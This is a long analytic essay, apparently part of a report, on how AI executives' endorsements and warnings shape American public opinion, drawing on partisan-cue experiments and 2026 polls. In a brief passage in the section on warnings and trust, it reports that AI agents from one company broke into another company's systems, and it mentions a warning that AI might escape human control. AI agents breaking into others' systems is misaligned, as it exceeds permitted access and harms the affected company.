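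*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared people who were told that AI had written an argument about a policy, people who were told that a human had written it, and people who saw no label. The AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive. People seem to have judged them mostly on their content.

A famous politician's name may change opinion more than an industry endorsement does. Verasight asked respondents about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and told a randomly chosen group that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error on that difference is about five points, so chance could explain it. The drop among Republicans was larger, from 59% to 48%.

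The contrast between Sanders and the anonymous scientist suggests that a messenger matters when the audience already has strong feelings about him. If so, the effect of an endorsement would depend on which AI executive made it. Musk might influence opinion much as Sanders did, while Amodei might have almost no effect, since fewer than half of American voters had heard of his company in March 2026. This is a guess based on two experiments that did not test executives, but it would be easy to check.

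Toscano and Stone (2026) carried out half of such a check in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* by showing American voters quotations about AI from well-known people without the names. Among these voters, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed with Altman's statement that AI would speed up scientific progress and make the future vastly better. Fewer agreed with the claim by Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs AI companies, that AI may be the best thing civilization has created (32% agreed and 31% disagreed). Pope Leo's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment received the most agreement, at 60%.

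If Toscano and Stone had left the names on for a random half of the sample, comparing the halves would have shown how much Altman's name helped or hurt him. But the quotation they chose was optimistic, so the result would have applied to his promises and not to his warnings.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, describe the closest design so far. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, job automation and the social effects of language models, then measured support for AI regulation policies. Their abstract gives no results and does not mention company executives among the sources.

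### Insurers, Apple and the Business Roundtable

Researchers have studied business endorsements more directly in other industries. These studies can suggest what might happen with AI, but they did not examine AI executives.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994) studied a case in which voters used an industry's position as a source cue, a shortcut for judging a policy by who supports it. In November 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing insurance measures. Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. Those who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters. Those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

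Knowing what insurers wanted helped voters who wanted the opposite. A driver who thought insurers wanted higher premiums could vote against any measure they supported without reading it. Proposition 103, which the industry opposed, was the only one of the five ballot measures to pass.

Many Americans could use an AI company's position in the same way. When Verasight asked people why AI companies propose regulations, only 9% thought the proposals were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Learning that Anthropic supported a bill would give that 43% a reason to like it less, and they might like a bill more if they learned that a company opposed it.

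Judging a law by the industry's position on it is harder for AI than it was for insurance. Californians had a good idea of what insurers wanted, but even specialists disagree about what Anthropic wants from a safety law. AI companies also disagree with each other: OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, so a voter could not have chosen a side by doing the opposite of what the industry wanted.

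Lupia also did not choose at random which voters learned the industry's position, so those who knew it may have voted as they did for other reasons.

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2019) used an experiment to test the influence of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, who had opposed Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act. According to *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023), Cook's opposition reduced public support for the law, but a chief executive's support for action on climate change had no effect.

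Most Americans had probably made up their minds about climate change before the experiment, while few people outside Indiana would have thought much about the state's new law. Bills about AI are more like the Indiana law in this respect, so executives have some hope of changing minds about them. But Cook had argued that the law would allow discrimination, and people who hadn't considered that may have responded to the argument rather than to Cook.

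Poliquin and Hou tested how politicians, rather than the public, respond to chief executives. They surveyed 514 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2023. All the officials read that police killings of Black men had increased debate about police reform. A randomly chosen group also read that the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, wanted a national registry of police misconduct and stricter standards for "no-knock" warrants, which let officers enter a home without announcing themselves. This added text named companies such as Walmart and Pepsi and explained why the executives supported the reforms.

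Poliquin and Hou found that the statement had no effect on the officials' average support, measured on a five-point scale (estimate 0.0, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). The interval rules out a large effect in either direction. The control group had seen neither the executives' names nor their reasons, so the result suggests that neither changed average support.

The average may combine opposite effects in the two parties. Support rose by 0.17 among Democrats and fell by 0.20 among Republicans. Neither change was statistically significant, and the difference between them, 0.37, narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054). Poliquin and Hou call these effects small. They are also what one would expect if the executives had persuaded Democrats and annoyed Republicans, but the sample of 514 people was too small to tell.

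Police reform has nothing to do with the business of Walmart or Pepsi, and their executives have no special knowledge of warrants. Amodei knows a great deal about AI and would have to obey the law he recommends. His knowledge probably makes his endorsement more persuasive, but his interest in the law probably weakens it. Local officials are also an unusual audience, because they deal with the police in their work and may have firmer opinions on warrants than voters have on AI testing.

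Poliquin and Hou ran a second experiment on how speaking out can hurt a chief executive's company. Officials imagined that a large company wanted to open a facility in their region. When they read that its chief executive had taken positions that most people in the community found objectionable, their willingness to meet him privately fell by 1.11 points on a five-point scale, and their willingness to support the company publicly fell by 1.14. Officials of both parties reacted this way, even in communities that badly wanted new business.

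An AI executive who calls for safety testing is unlikely to get the same reception, because nearly nine in ten Americans want such tests. The experiment is more relevant to executives who oppose popular rules or predict that their products will put half of a town's young office workers out of work.

### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give everyone the same description of a bill and vary only the endorsement. Some participants would see no endorsement. Others would read that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the unnamed head of a large AI company, or a university AI researcher supports the bill. Comparing the responses to Amodei and the unnamed executive would show how much of the effect of Amodei's endorsement comes from his job. Including the researcher would show whether an endorsement from outside the industry changes opinion more.

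In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) used a large experiment to separate the effect of political leaders' messages about immigration from the effect of the leaders' identities. Researchers could do the same for AI by pairing each messenger with more than one argument for the bill, such as one about jobs and one about extinction.

The bill should be real, because people may support "regulation" in general but dislike the actual provisions. It should also be controversial. If 89% of people support it before hearing any endorsement, an endorsement can raise support by at most 11 points but could lower it by much more. Describing the bill's drawbacks, such as delays to useful products, would probably bring support closer to 50%. All of the messengers should actually support the bill, so that the researchers don't have to invent endorsements and tell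 participants the truth afterward.

Researchers should ask about party before showing the endorsement, because reading it could affect how some people describe their politics. They should also randomize separately among Democrats, Republicans and independents, so that each version reaches a similar mix of parties. Afterward they should check whether participants remember who endorsed the bill. If nobody noticed the name, it was poorly placed, and the experiment can't show whether the endorsement changes opinion.

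Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that support for the bill is about 50% and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the people say yes, and 0.05 is the effect. Brodeur and colleagues' calculation provides a check. They needed 394 people per group to detect an effect equivalent to ten points near 50%. Detecting an effect half that size requires four times as many people, or 1,576 per group.

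To test whether the endorsement affects Democrats and Republicans differently, researchers must estimate its effect in each party and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses half the sample, which doubles its variance, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. Detecting a five-point difference between the parties therefore requires four times as many people as detecting a five-point overall effect. The table gives total sample sizes for comparing one endorsement with none, assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and excluding independents.

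| Size to detect | Total for an overall effect | Total for a difference between parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 790 | about 3,140 |
| 5 points | about 3,140 | about 12,600 |
| 2 points | about 19,600 | about 78,500 |

Testing all four versions of the endorsement would take about 6,300 people to detect five-point effects, and about 25,000 to detect party differences of that size. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people would have little chance of detecting either, so a small experiment that finds no difference between the parties is not good evidence that there isn't one.

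Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking for opinions before and after the endorsement on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of the variation between people comes from opinions they already held, and the earlier answer accounts for it. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the required sample falls by 64%, from 1,570 people per group to about 565. The study of AI labels used this method, and according to its power calculation, 500 people per label would be enough to detect a three-point difference on that scale. However, people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent, which would make the endorsement's effect look smaller than it is.

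The experiment should also show half of each group a rebuttal, such as David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. If an endorsement raised support by five points but one hostile sentence erased the gain, the endorsement would be of little use to the bill's supporters.

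## How party identity changes the response

President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Republicans who heard both men had to weigh the head of an AI company against their party's leader, while Democrats heard the dismissal from a president most of them oppose. Either group might give a message less weight because its messenger is associated with the other party or distrusted by their own, a response called partisan discounting. Researchers have studied this mostly with politicians as messengers, but their results suggest when it would affect how people respond to an AI executive.

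### When party outweighs policy

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave American college students a newspaper report about a state welfare proposal he had invented. He chose students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. Some read about a generous program, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and added full medical insurance, food stamps and a guaranteed job afterward. Others read about a stringent program, which paid $250 a month for at most 18 months and offered no food stamps, housing or training.

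Cohen also varied which party backed the program. In one version, 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported it. In the other, he swapped the percentages. The table shows the average support of 72 students on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| Program | Backed by | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
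| Stringent | Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous | Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent | Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported a harsh program if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported a lavish one if Republicans did. When Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they mostly credited the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government, and said the parties had very little influence.

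Without party information, another group of liberals preferred the generous program, 4.75 to 3.31. The preference reversed when the stringent program had Democratic support and the generous one had Republican support. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as readily as those who said they knew little. In a third study, conservatives who learned the parties' positions recalled about as many details of the programs as those who didn't, so they had not just looked for the party label instead of reading the article.

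Cohen argues that a party's position changes what a policy's details seem to mean. A Republican who learns that other Republicans support a job training program may see it as teaching useful skills rather than as a handout. Similarly, a law requiring AI safety tests could look like a sensible inspection or like red tape. Cohen expected party cues to matter most when a proposal is open to interpretation, as most AI bills are for most voters. But he expected them to matter only when the group is relevant to the issue. The name of OpenAI's Sam Altman can therefore act as a party cue only for people who associate him with a party.

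These effects are probably larger than any an AI executive could have. Each study had fewer than 80 students, all of them committed partisans, and most of the articles quoted politicians' arguments as well as reporting their votes. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen removed the quotations, and news that Democrats opposed the generous program still lowered support for it from 5.20 to 4.07.

### Following one's own side or rejecting the other

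In Cohen's articles, whenever one party supported a program, the other opposed it. A liberal who turned against a Republican program may have been following the Democrats, avoiding the Republicans, or both. *Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) separated these possibilities in survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election.

*Polarizing Cues* examined two issues, immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position. According to a 2014 post with the same title, one group read only a description of the policy, a second also read that Obama supported it, and a third read that McCain did. Obama's support did not persuade Democrats, and McCain's did not persuade Republicans. But Democrats were more likely to oppose a policy if they read that McCain supported it, and Republicans were more likely to oppose one if they read that Obama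 did. In another experiment, President George W. Bush's endorsement also increased opposition among Democrats and had no effect on Republicans.

The reminder may have had no effect because people already knew where their own candidate stood. If so, the finding would apply less to AI, since few voters know where any politician stands on testing AI models. The backlash is harder to explain this way, and it is consistent with the drop in Republican support that Verasight found when it attached Bernie Sanders's name to the AI stock proposal.

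Nicholson also compared the effects of politicians and party labels, and concluded that only the politicians polarized opinion. If disliked individuals matter more than the groups they belong to, an executive with a strong public image would be a riskier endorser than a company that people vaguely associate with one side.

### Speaking against the party's line

A politician from the other party isn't always a bad messenger. The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe one such case in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt’s EPA denies climate science* (2018). They recruited 1,338 Americans online to read an article in which a Republican senator, James Inhofe, questioned climate science. One group read only this. The others also read a correction explaining the scientific consensus, which came from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

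The Republican politicians were the most persuasive source for Republicans and independents. They moved opinion on whether climate change is a serious problem by as much as 15% more than the scientists did. Even Democrats agreed more with climate science after a Republican's correction than after a Democrat's.

Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who defends climate science is persuasive because doing so is rare and may hurt the speaker politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, they add that such statements are more surprising to everyone. Cohen had found something similar among his students, who rated a generous program higher than a stringent one if Republicans backed the generous one. Both results resemble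 those of experiments on people who argue against their own interests.

The result for Republicans is less certain than the headline suggests. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so roughly 67 of them saw each version of the article.

Democrats in Nicholson's study reacted against McCain even when he agreed with Obama, while Democrats in Benegal and Scruggs's study responded well to Republicans who agreed with them. This may be because Nicholson's participants saw a name and a position, so McCain looked like an ordinary Republican backing an ordinary Republican policy. Benegal and Scruggs's participants first read a Republican senator's view and then saw other Republicans contradict it. Breaking with the party may help only when the audience can see the break.

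That condition is hard to meet on AI, because many voters don't know what the Republican position is. In a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of how the president was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure (*Trump and AI*, 2026). When Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," a Republican who didn't know that the president disagreed would not have seen Musk as taking a risk.

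A Republican politician might be a better messenger than any executive. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has said that AI works "against the working man" and is installing a rich and powerful elite. Toscano and Stone found that 44% of voters agreed with that statement without knowing who had made it, and 35% agreed with David Sacks that the government should clear away red tape to help American AI companies win. Hawley's statement might have persuaded more Republicans if it had carried his name.

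### Arguments still count

Later research suggests that party loyalty weakens the effect of arguments less than Cohen's work indicated. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports a large experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. American partisans read arguments and evidence that contradicted their own party leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden.

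The leader's position did not make people noticeably less receptive to the argument. David Rand, one of the researchers, writes in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that partisans treated the leader's position and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. If people respond the same way on AI, a Republican who hears Amodei's case for testing and then Trump's dismissal might end up close to where he started, because the two messages moved him in opposite directions. Without Amodei's argument, he would have moved further toward Trump's position.

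The amount of detail in a message may also affect the response. Ryan McKay, a psychologist at Royal Holloway, University of London, and a colleague found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Clear information doesn't always reduce the influence of party, since Cohen's students had plenty of detail and still followed their parties. But an executive who explains what a bill requires probably gives partisans more information to judge it by than one who only says that AI needs regulation.

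### Which party each executive is associated with

AI companies have quickly become associated with political parties, some more than others. In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of America's most visible brands, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points. It also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, and it ranked 15th of the 100 brands overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

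John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that Americans had thought of big technology companies as left-leaning for a decade, and that every AI firm in the poll except Anthropic had since "shifted to the right." The Washington Times (2026) exaggerated when it wrote that Democrats had almost no favorable view of these companies, because many Democrats could still like OpenAI even with a 12-point difference between two groups' scores.

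Anthropic's small gap is surprising, because the company had a bitter public dispute with the Trump administration earlier in 2026. It refused to let the government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Perhaps the dispute lost Anthropic some Republican admirers and gained it some Democratic ones, which offset the Republican lean of AI companies in general. Or perhaps too few people had heard about it. The poll first included Anthropic in 2026, according to the Washington Times, so there is no earlier score to compare. If the first explanation is right, the gap could widen once either effect weakens.

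These are ratings of companies. The clearest party figures for individual executives come from the market research firm EMI (2025), which asked Americans how favorably they viewed five technology leaders.

| Executive | Favorable among Republicans | Favorable among Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 62% | 16% | 46 points |
| Jeff Bezos (Amazon) | 44% | 23% | 21 points |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 37% | 20% | 17 points |
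| Tim Cook (Apple) | 39% | 30% | 9 points |

Altman's favorable rating was highest among Republicans, at 29%. Across the whole sample, 21% viewed him favorably and 24% unfavorably, while more than half held neither opinion. His name is therefore a much weaker party cue than Musk's.

The percentages are unreliable. EMI drew its respondents from several online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, and 47% of respondents in one panel liked Altman, compared with only 10% in another. The 46-point difference for Musk is probably too large to come from differences between panels, but the 9-point difference for Cook could. EMI published the survey in May 2025, while Musk was working for the Trump administration. EMI did not ask about Amodei. CNBC's survey of young adults did include him, but Wilkins gives no results by party, and most respondents distrusted all nine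 executives.

### Why Republicans can like the companies and reject the warnings

In Engagious's July 2026 focus groups, liberals found the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Republicans think better of AI companies than Democrats do. Partisan distrust of the messengers is a poor explanation, because Musk was the executive Republicans liked most. The handful of focus groups may have been unrepresentative, but there are also reasons to think both findings are right.

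A good reputation does not necessarily make a company credible when it warns of danger. Gerzema linked the companies' shift to the right to their innovation and market dominance. Someone who admires OpenAI for those reasons has no special reason to believe that its products are dangerous, and may find it odd that its chief executive does. A Democrat who already dislikes the company can take the same warning as an admission. If so, the warnings work better with Democrats mainly because they match what Democrats already think, rather than because Democrats trust the speaker.

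Views of China may also explain part of the difference. In a September Politico poll, 63% of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the American lead. Such a voter could believe Amodei about the danger and still reject his call for a slowdown. This doesn't fully explain why conservatives in the focus groups were unconvinced by the warning itself, but people often judge a warning by the remedy they expect to follow.

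Axios suggests that Trump's support may reassure some Republicans about AI, but his influence has limits. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while only 28% thought that Trump did. Most Republicans either disagreed with his priorities on AI or didn't know what they were.

Nobody seems to have asked the same people both how much they like an executive and whether they believe his warnings. If Republicans who admire Musk believed him more than other Republicans do, trust would matter, and something else about the warnings would have to explain why conservatives resist them. If they believed him no more than other Republicans do, improving an executive's image among Republicans would not help get a warning across.

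### Agreement on regulation

Republicans can want more regulation without finding the warnings convincing. In the University of Southern California's October survey, 86% of Democrats, 72% of independents and others, and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin. Even among daily AI users, the figure was 73%. Most Republicans also had no trust at all in big technology companies on data center development.

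The parties are further apart on the pace of AI. In the late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

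Climate change shows how far apart the parties can move on a scientific question. The last row of the table comes from a March 2018 Gallup poll that Benegal and Scruggs cite.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (USC) | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
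| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Human activity causes global warming (Gallup) | 89% | 35% | 54 points |

The questions are too different for an exact comparison, and the climate question asks about a fact rather than a preference. Still, most Republicans are on the same side as Democrats on all three AI questions.

People who agree that the government does too little may also disagree about a specific bill. Democrats who gave this answer in 2026 may partly have been criticizing a Republican administration. Republicans had no such motive, which makes their 68% more impressive, but they may also trust the administration more to write the rules. In a 2025 Pew survey that The Washington Times cites, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who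 lean Democratic. A bill that gave new powers to Trump's Commerce Department might therefore worry some of the Democrats who most want regulation.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small one. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

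Results this divided are what one would expect if most voters were unsure where each party stood on AI. They also mean that many people have not yet received the kind of cue that Cohen's students followed.

### Whether endorsements could divide the parties

Opinion on AI has begun to split by party, but executives' endorsements don't seem to have started the split. Since April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones has run an automated survey that asks 11 Americans a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) analyzes 8,551 responses through May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

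Republicans became more supportive of AI than Democrats in December 2024 and stayed that way. They had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the month before, and Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. His data can't prove this, since much else happened that winter. But the parties had already split before the calls for a slowdown in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that those calls divided them.

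Jones's data also suggest that executives did not start the overall decline. He estimates that support peaked around April 18, 2025, with a margin of error of about five weeks. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs came in late May, just outside that range. The estimate is rough because it comes from fitting two straight lines to noisy data, and the warning may still have made the later decline steeper.

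Sophie Borwein and colleagues concluded from a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada that ambitious politicians could widen the split by exploiting people's different beliefs about AI (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as an economic threat favored policies to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. These beliefs already lined up with political preferences.

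An experiment on political messages about AI gave less cause for alarm. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs, attributed to a fictitious politician, while a control group read no statement.

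In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Battiston and colleagues also asked whether people would sign a petition on the subject, and about 45% of the control group were willing. The optimistic statement reduced willingness by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad.

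If executives' statements work in the same way, a balanced message like Altman's mix of hope and anxiety before the Senate in 2023 might make listeners slightly more likely to want regulation but slightly less likely to do anything about it. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment involved invented politicians and the economy, not executives and AI safety.

The optimistic statement swayed people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, so the statements did not push people toward opposite extremes. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by political ideology. A follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later found no lasting effect on policy views.

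This is reassuring about arguments, but it is weak evidence about party cues, because the politician was fictitious and partisans had no real figure to follow or reject. Battiston and colleagues also finished their fieldwork the day before the 2024 election, just before Republicans overtook Democrats in Jones's data. The same words from Trump, or from an executive voters associate with him, might have divided people in a way that an invented speaker could not.

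Suppose that voters came to see Amodei as an ally of the Democrats, and that his endorsement of a bill then lowered Republican support by 11 points, as much as Sanders's name lowered it for the stock proposal. If 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans had supported the bill beforehand, Republican support would fall to 57%, still a majority, and the gap between the parties would grow from 18 points to 29. If Musk endorsed the bill instead and Democratic support fell by 11 points, to 75%, the gap would shrink to 7 points. With equal numbers in each party, the two endorsements would reduce overall support by the same amount, although the parties would appear to agree more after Musk's.

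An endorsement could also divide the parties indirectly, by provoking a politician to answer it. Amodei's call for a slowdown gave Trump an occasion to dismiss the danger, and many more Americans have an opinion of Trump than of Amodei. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that by late October Democrats were making anxiety about AI a campaign issue for the 2028 presidential election. If candidates campaign on AI for two years, voters will learn which party supports which rules whether or not any executive endorses them.

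## Whether warnings build or erode trust in the industry

When an AI executive says that AI could cause a catastrophe, listeners may respect the company's honesty, or they may ask why it keeps building something so dangerous. Psychologists have found that people can benefit from admitting their own faults, but these experiments apply only partly to AI companies.

### Honest or reckless

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own side before their opponents can, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in 1993 on college students who acted as jurors in a criminal case and a civil one. Some students never heard the damaging fact, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and some heard it first from the lawyer whose case it hurt. The fact did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first, apparently because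 the students found that side more credible.

The tactic limited the harm from a fact the jurors were going to hear anyway. It doesn't follow that a company should volunteer something nobody else would reveal. That distinction hardly matters for AI, because independent scientists and former employees give the same warnings as the executives.

The experiments are a better guide to admissions of specific failures than to warnings about future dangers. OpenAI made such an admission when it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which could have made the break-in public itself. Dario Amodei's warning that AI might escape human control is less of a confession, because the danger lies in the future and his competitors share it.

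An AI company that warns of catastrophe also differs from a defendant who admits to an old conviction, because the company wants to continue the work that might cause the catastrophe. Amodei argues that a careful company should lead because others would build the technology anyway. A listener who rejects that argument will find Anthropic more reckless the more she believes its warnings. An executive could therefore lose the public's trust by convincing people of the danger.

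Warnings about jobs may be especially likely to backfire, because many people suspect that AI companies want the outcome they warn about. CBS News (2026) asked American adults in May 2026 which uses of AI the companies were trying to encourage. Seventy-eight percent said replacing human workers, and the same share said giving the companies more power, although 71% also said scientific and medical advances. Many of these people may take Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs as a statement of what the companies intend.

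Some critics give Anthropic no credit for candor. The technology writer Om Malik complained in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026) that the company had named its most powerful model Mythos, after a kind of story that people receive rather than verify. He called its manner "authority posing as confessional cosplay," and cited Amodei's talk of an inevitable "rite of passage" for humanity as another example. A product name is weak evidence, and Anthropic has since let outside evaluators inspect its work. But Malik is right that people can't check a prophecy the way they can check a safety test.

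An experiment could test the two predictions against each other, though nobody appears to have published one. Participants would read about an invented AI company whose model breaks into another firm's systems. A random half would first read that the company's chief executive had warned of such attacks. Within each half, some would read that the company had postponed its next model, and others that it had carried on. If candor earns trust, participants should trust the company more after the break-in if it had given a warning. If a warning makes a company look reckless only when it keeps building, the warning should raise trust in the company that postponed and lower trust in the one that didn't.

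### The dispute among executives

Sam Altman thinks the warnings of his rival Dario Amodei are bad for the industry. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that Amodei repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners were allowed to use it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said doomerism had not helped.

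Fear could help Anthropic sell its products and still damage the industry. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, repeats the charge that warnings of extinction are also advertising. If he is right, Anthropic alone gains the extra sales, while every AI company shares the public's dislike of AI. Altman would then have good reason to object even if the warnings helped Amodei. He would also have a commercial reason, since their companies compete for the same customers.

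Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a more serious complaint in April 2026, shortly after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The authorities found a manifesto in which the man warned that AI would cause human extinction. Lehane said that putting such ideas into the world could "have consequences," Angelo reports. He criticized both the people who promise everyone a beach house and a life of painting watercolors and, at the other extreme, "doomers" with a very dark view of humanity. He wanted AI companies to explain why the technology would be good for people and their families.

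The attack gives executives a reason to choose their words carefully, but it is poor evidence that their warnings cause violence. Independent scientists had been warning of extinction for years, and nobody has shown whose words, if anyone's, influenced the man. Angelo also describes a shooting at the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data center. The shooter left a sign that read "no data centers," a grievance that has little to do with extinction.

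In August, Altman extended his criticism to the whole field, saying on a podcast that AI builders had talked for years about extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits well, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. He suggested promising people "more power and personal freedom" and parodied the industry's usual message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts."

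Altman's own warnings make him an awkward advocate of reassurance. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction, said in late July 2026 that developers might have to slow down, and joined Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. By early October he was telling Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" for the sake of its benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). A person can consistently believe that a technology is dangerous, worth having and badly explained, but someone who heard the 2026 statements within ten weeks might not know whether OpenAI wanted her to worry.

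After the podcast, other commentators said that the public was rejecting the bargain itself, in which people bear the risks and have to trust the companies, rather than the industry's message. An Anthropic survey gives this view some support. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, Americans most often chose legal liability for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%), and a better explanation of AI's benefits would provide neither.

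A company that stays silent about a danger also risks losing public trust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that warns the public is certain to lose 5 points of trust, while a silent one loses 20 if someone exposes the danger and nothing otherwise. Silence is then better for the company's reputation only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Exposure is likely in an industry whose employees resign in public and whose AI agents have broken into another company's systems.

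Lehane could accept this argument, because he objected to extreme predictions, not to disclosing real failures. A company could stop forecasting mass unemployment and still publish every incident.

If AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a warning that makes people trust Anthropic less may still give them a more accurate view of the company.

### Changes in public opinion

Public opinion of AI has worsened as the warnings have grown louder, as would be expected if alarming talk harms AI's standing. But other events over the same period could also explain the decline.

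NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about AI between February 27 and March 3, 2026, a month after Amodei's essay on its risks. Twenty-six percent felt positive, 27% neutral and 46% negative. By net rating, AI was slightly less popular than the immigration agency ICE and slightly more popular than the Democratic Party. NBC listed no earlier figure for AI, so the poll can't show whether AI had become less popular.

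Other pollsters have asked the same question more than once. The table includes Pew results, which Tangermann (2026) cites in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, and Reuters/Ipsos results, which Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The figures on anger come from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

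| Opinion | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) | Tangermann |
| Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) | Rutgers University |
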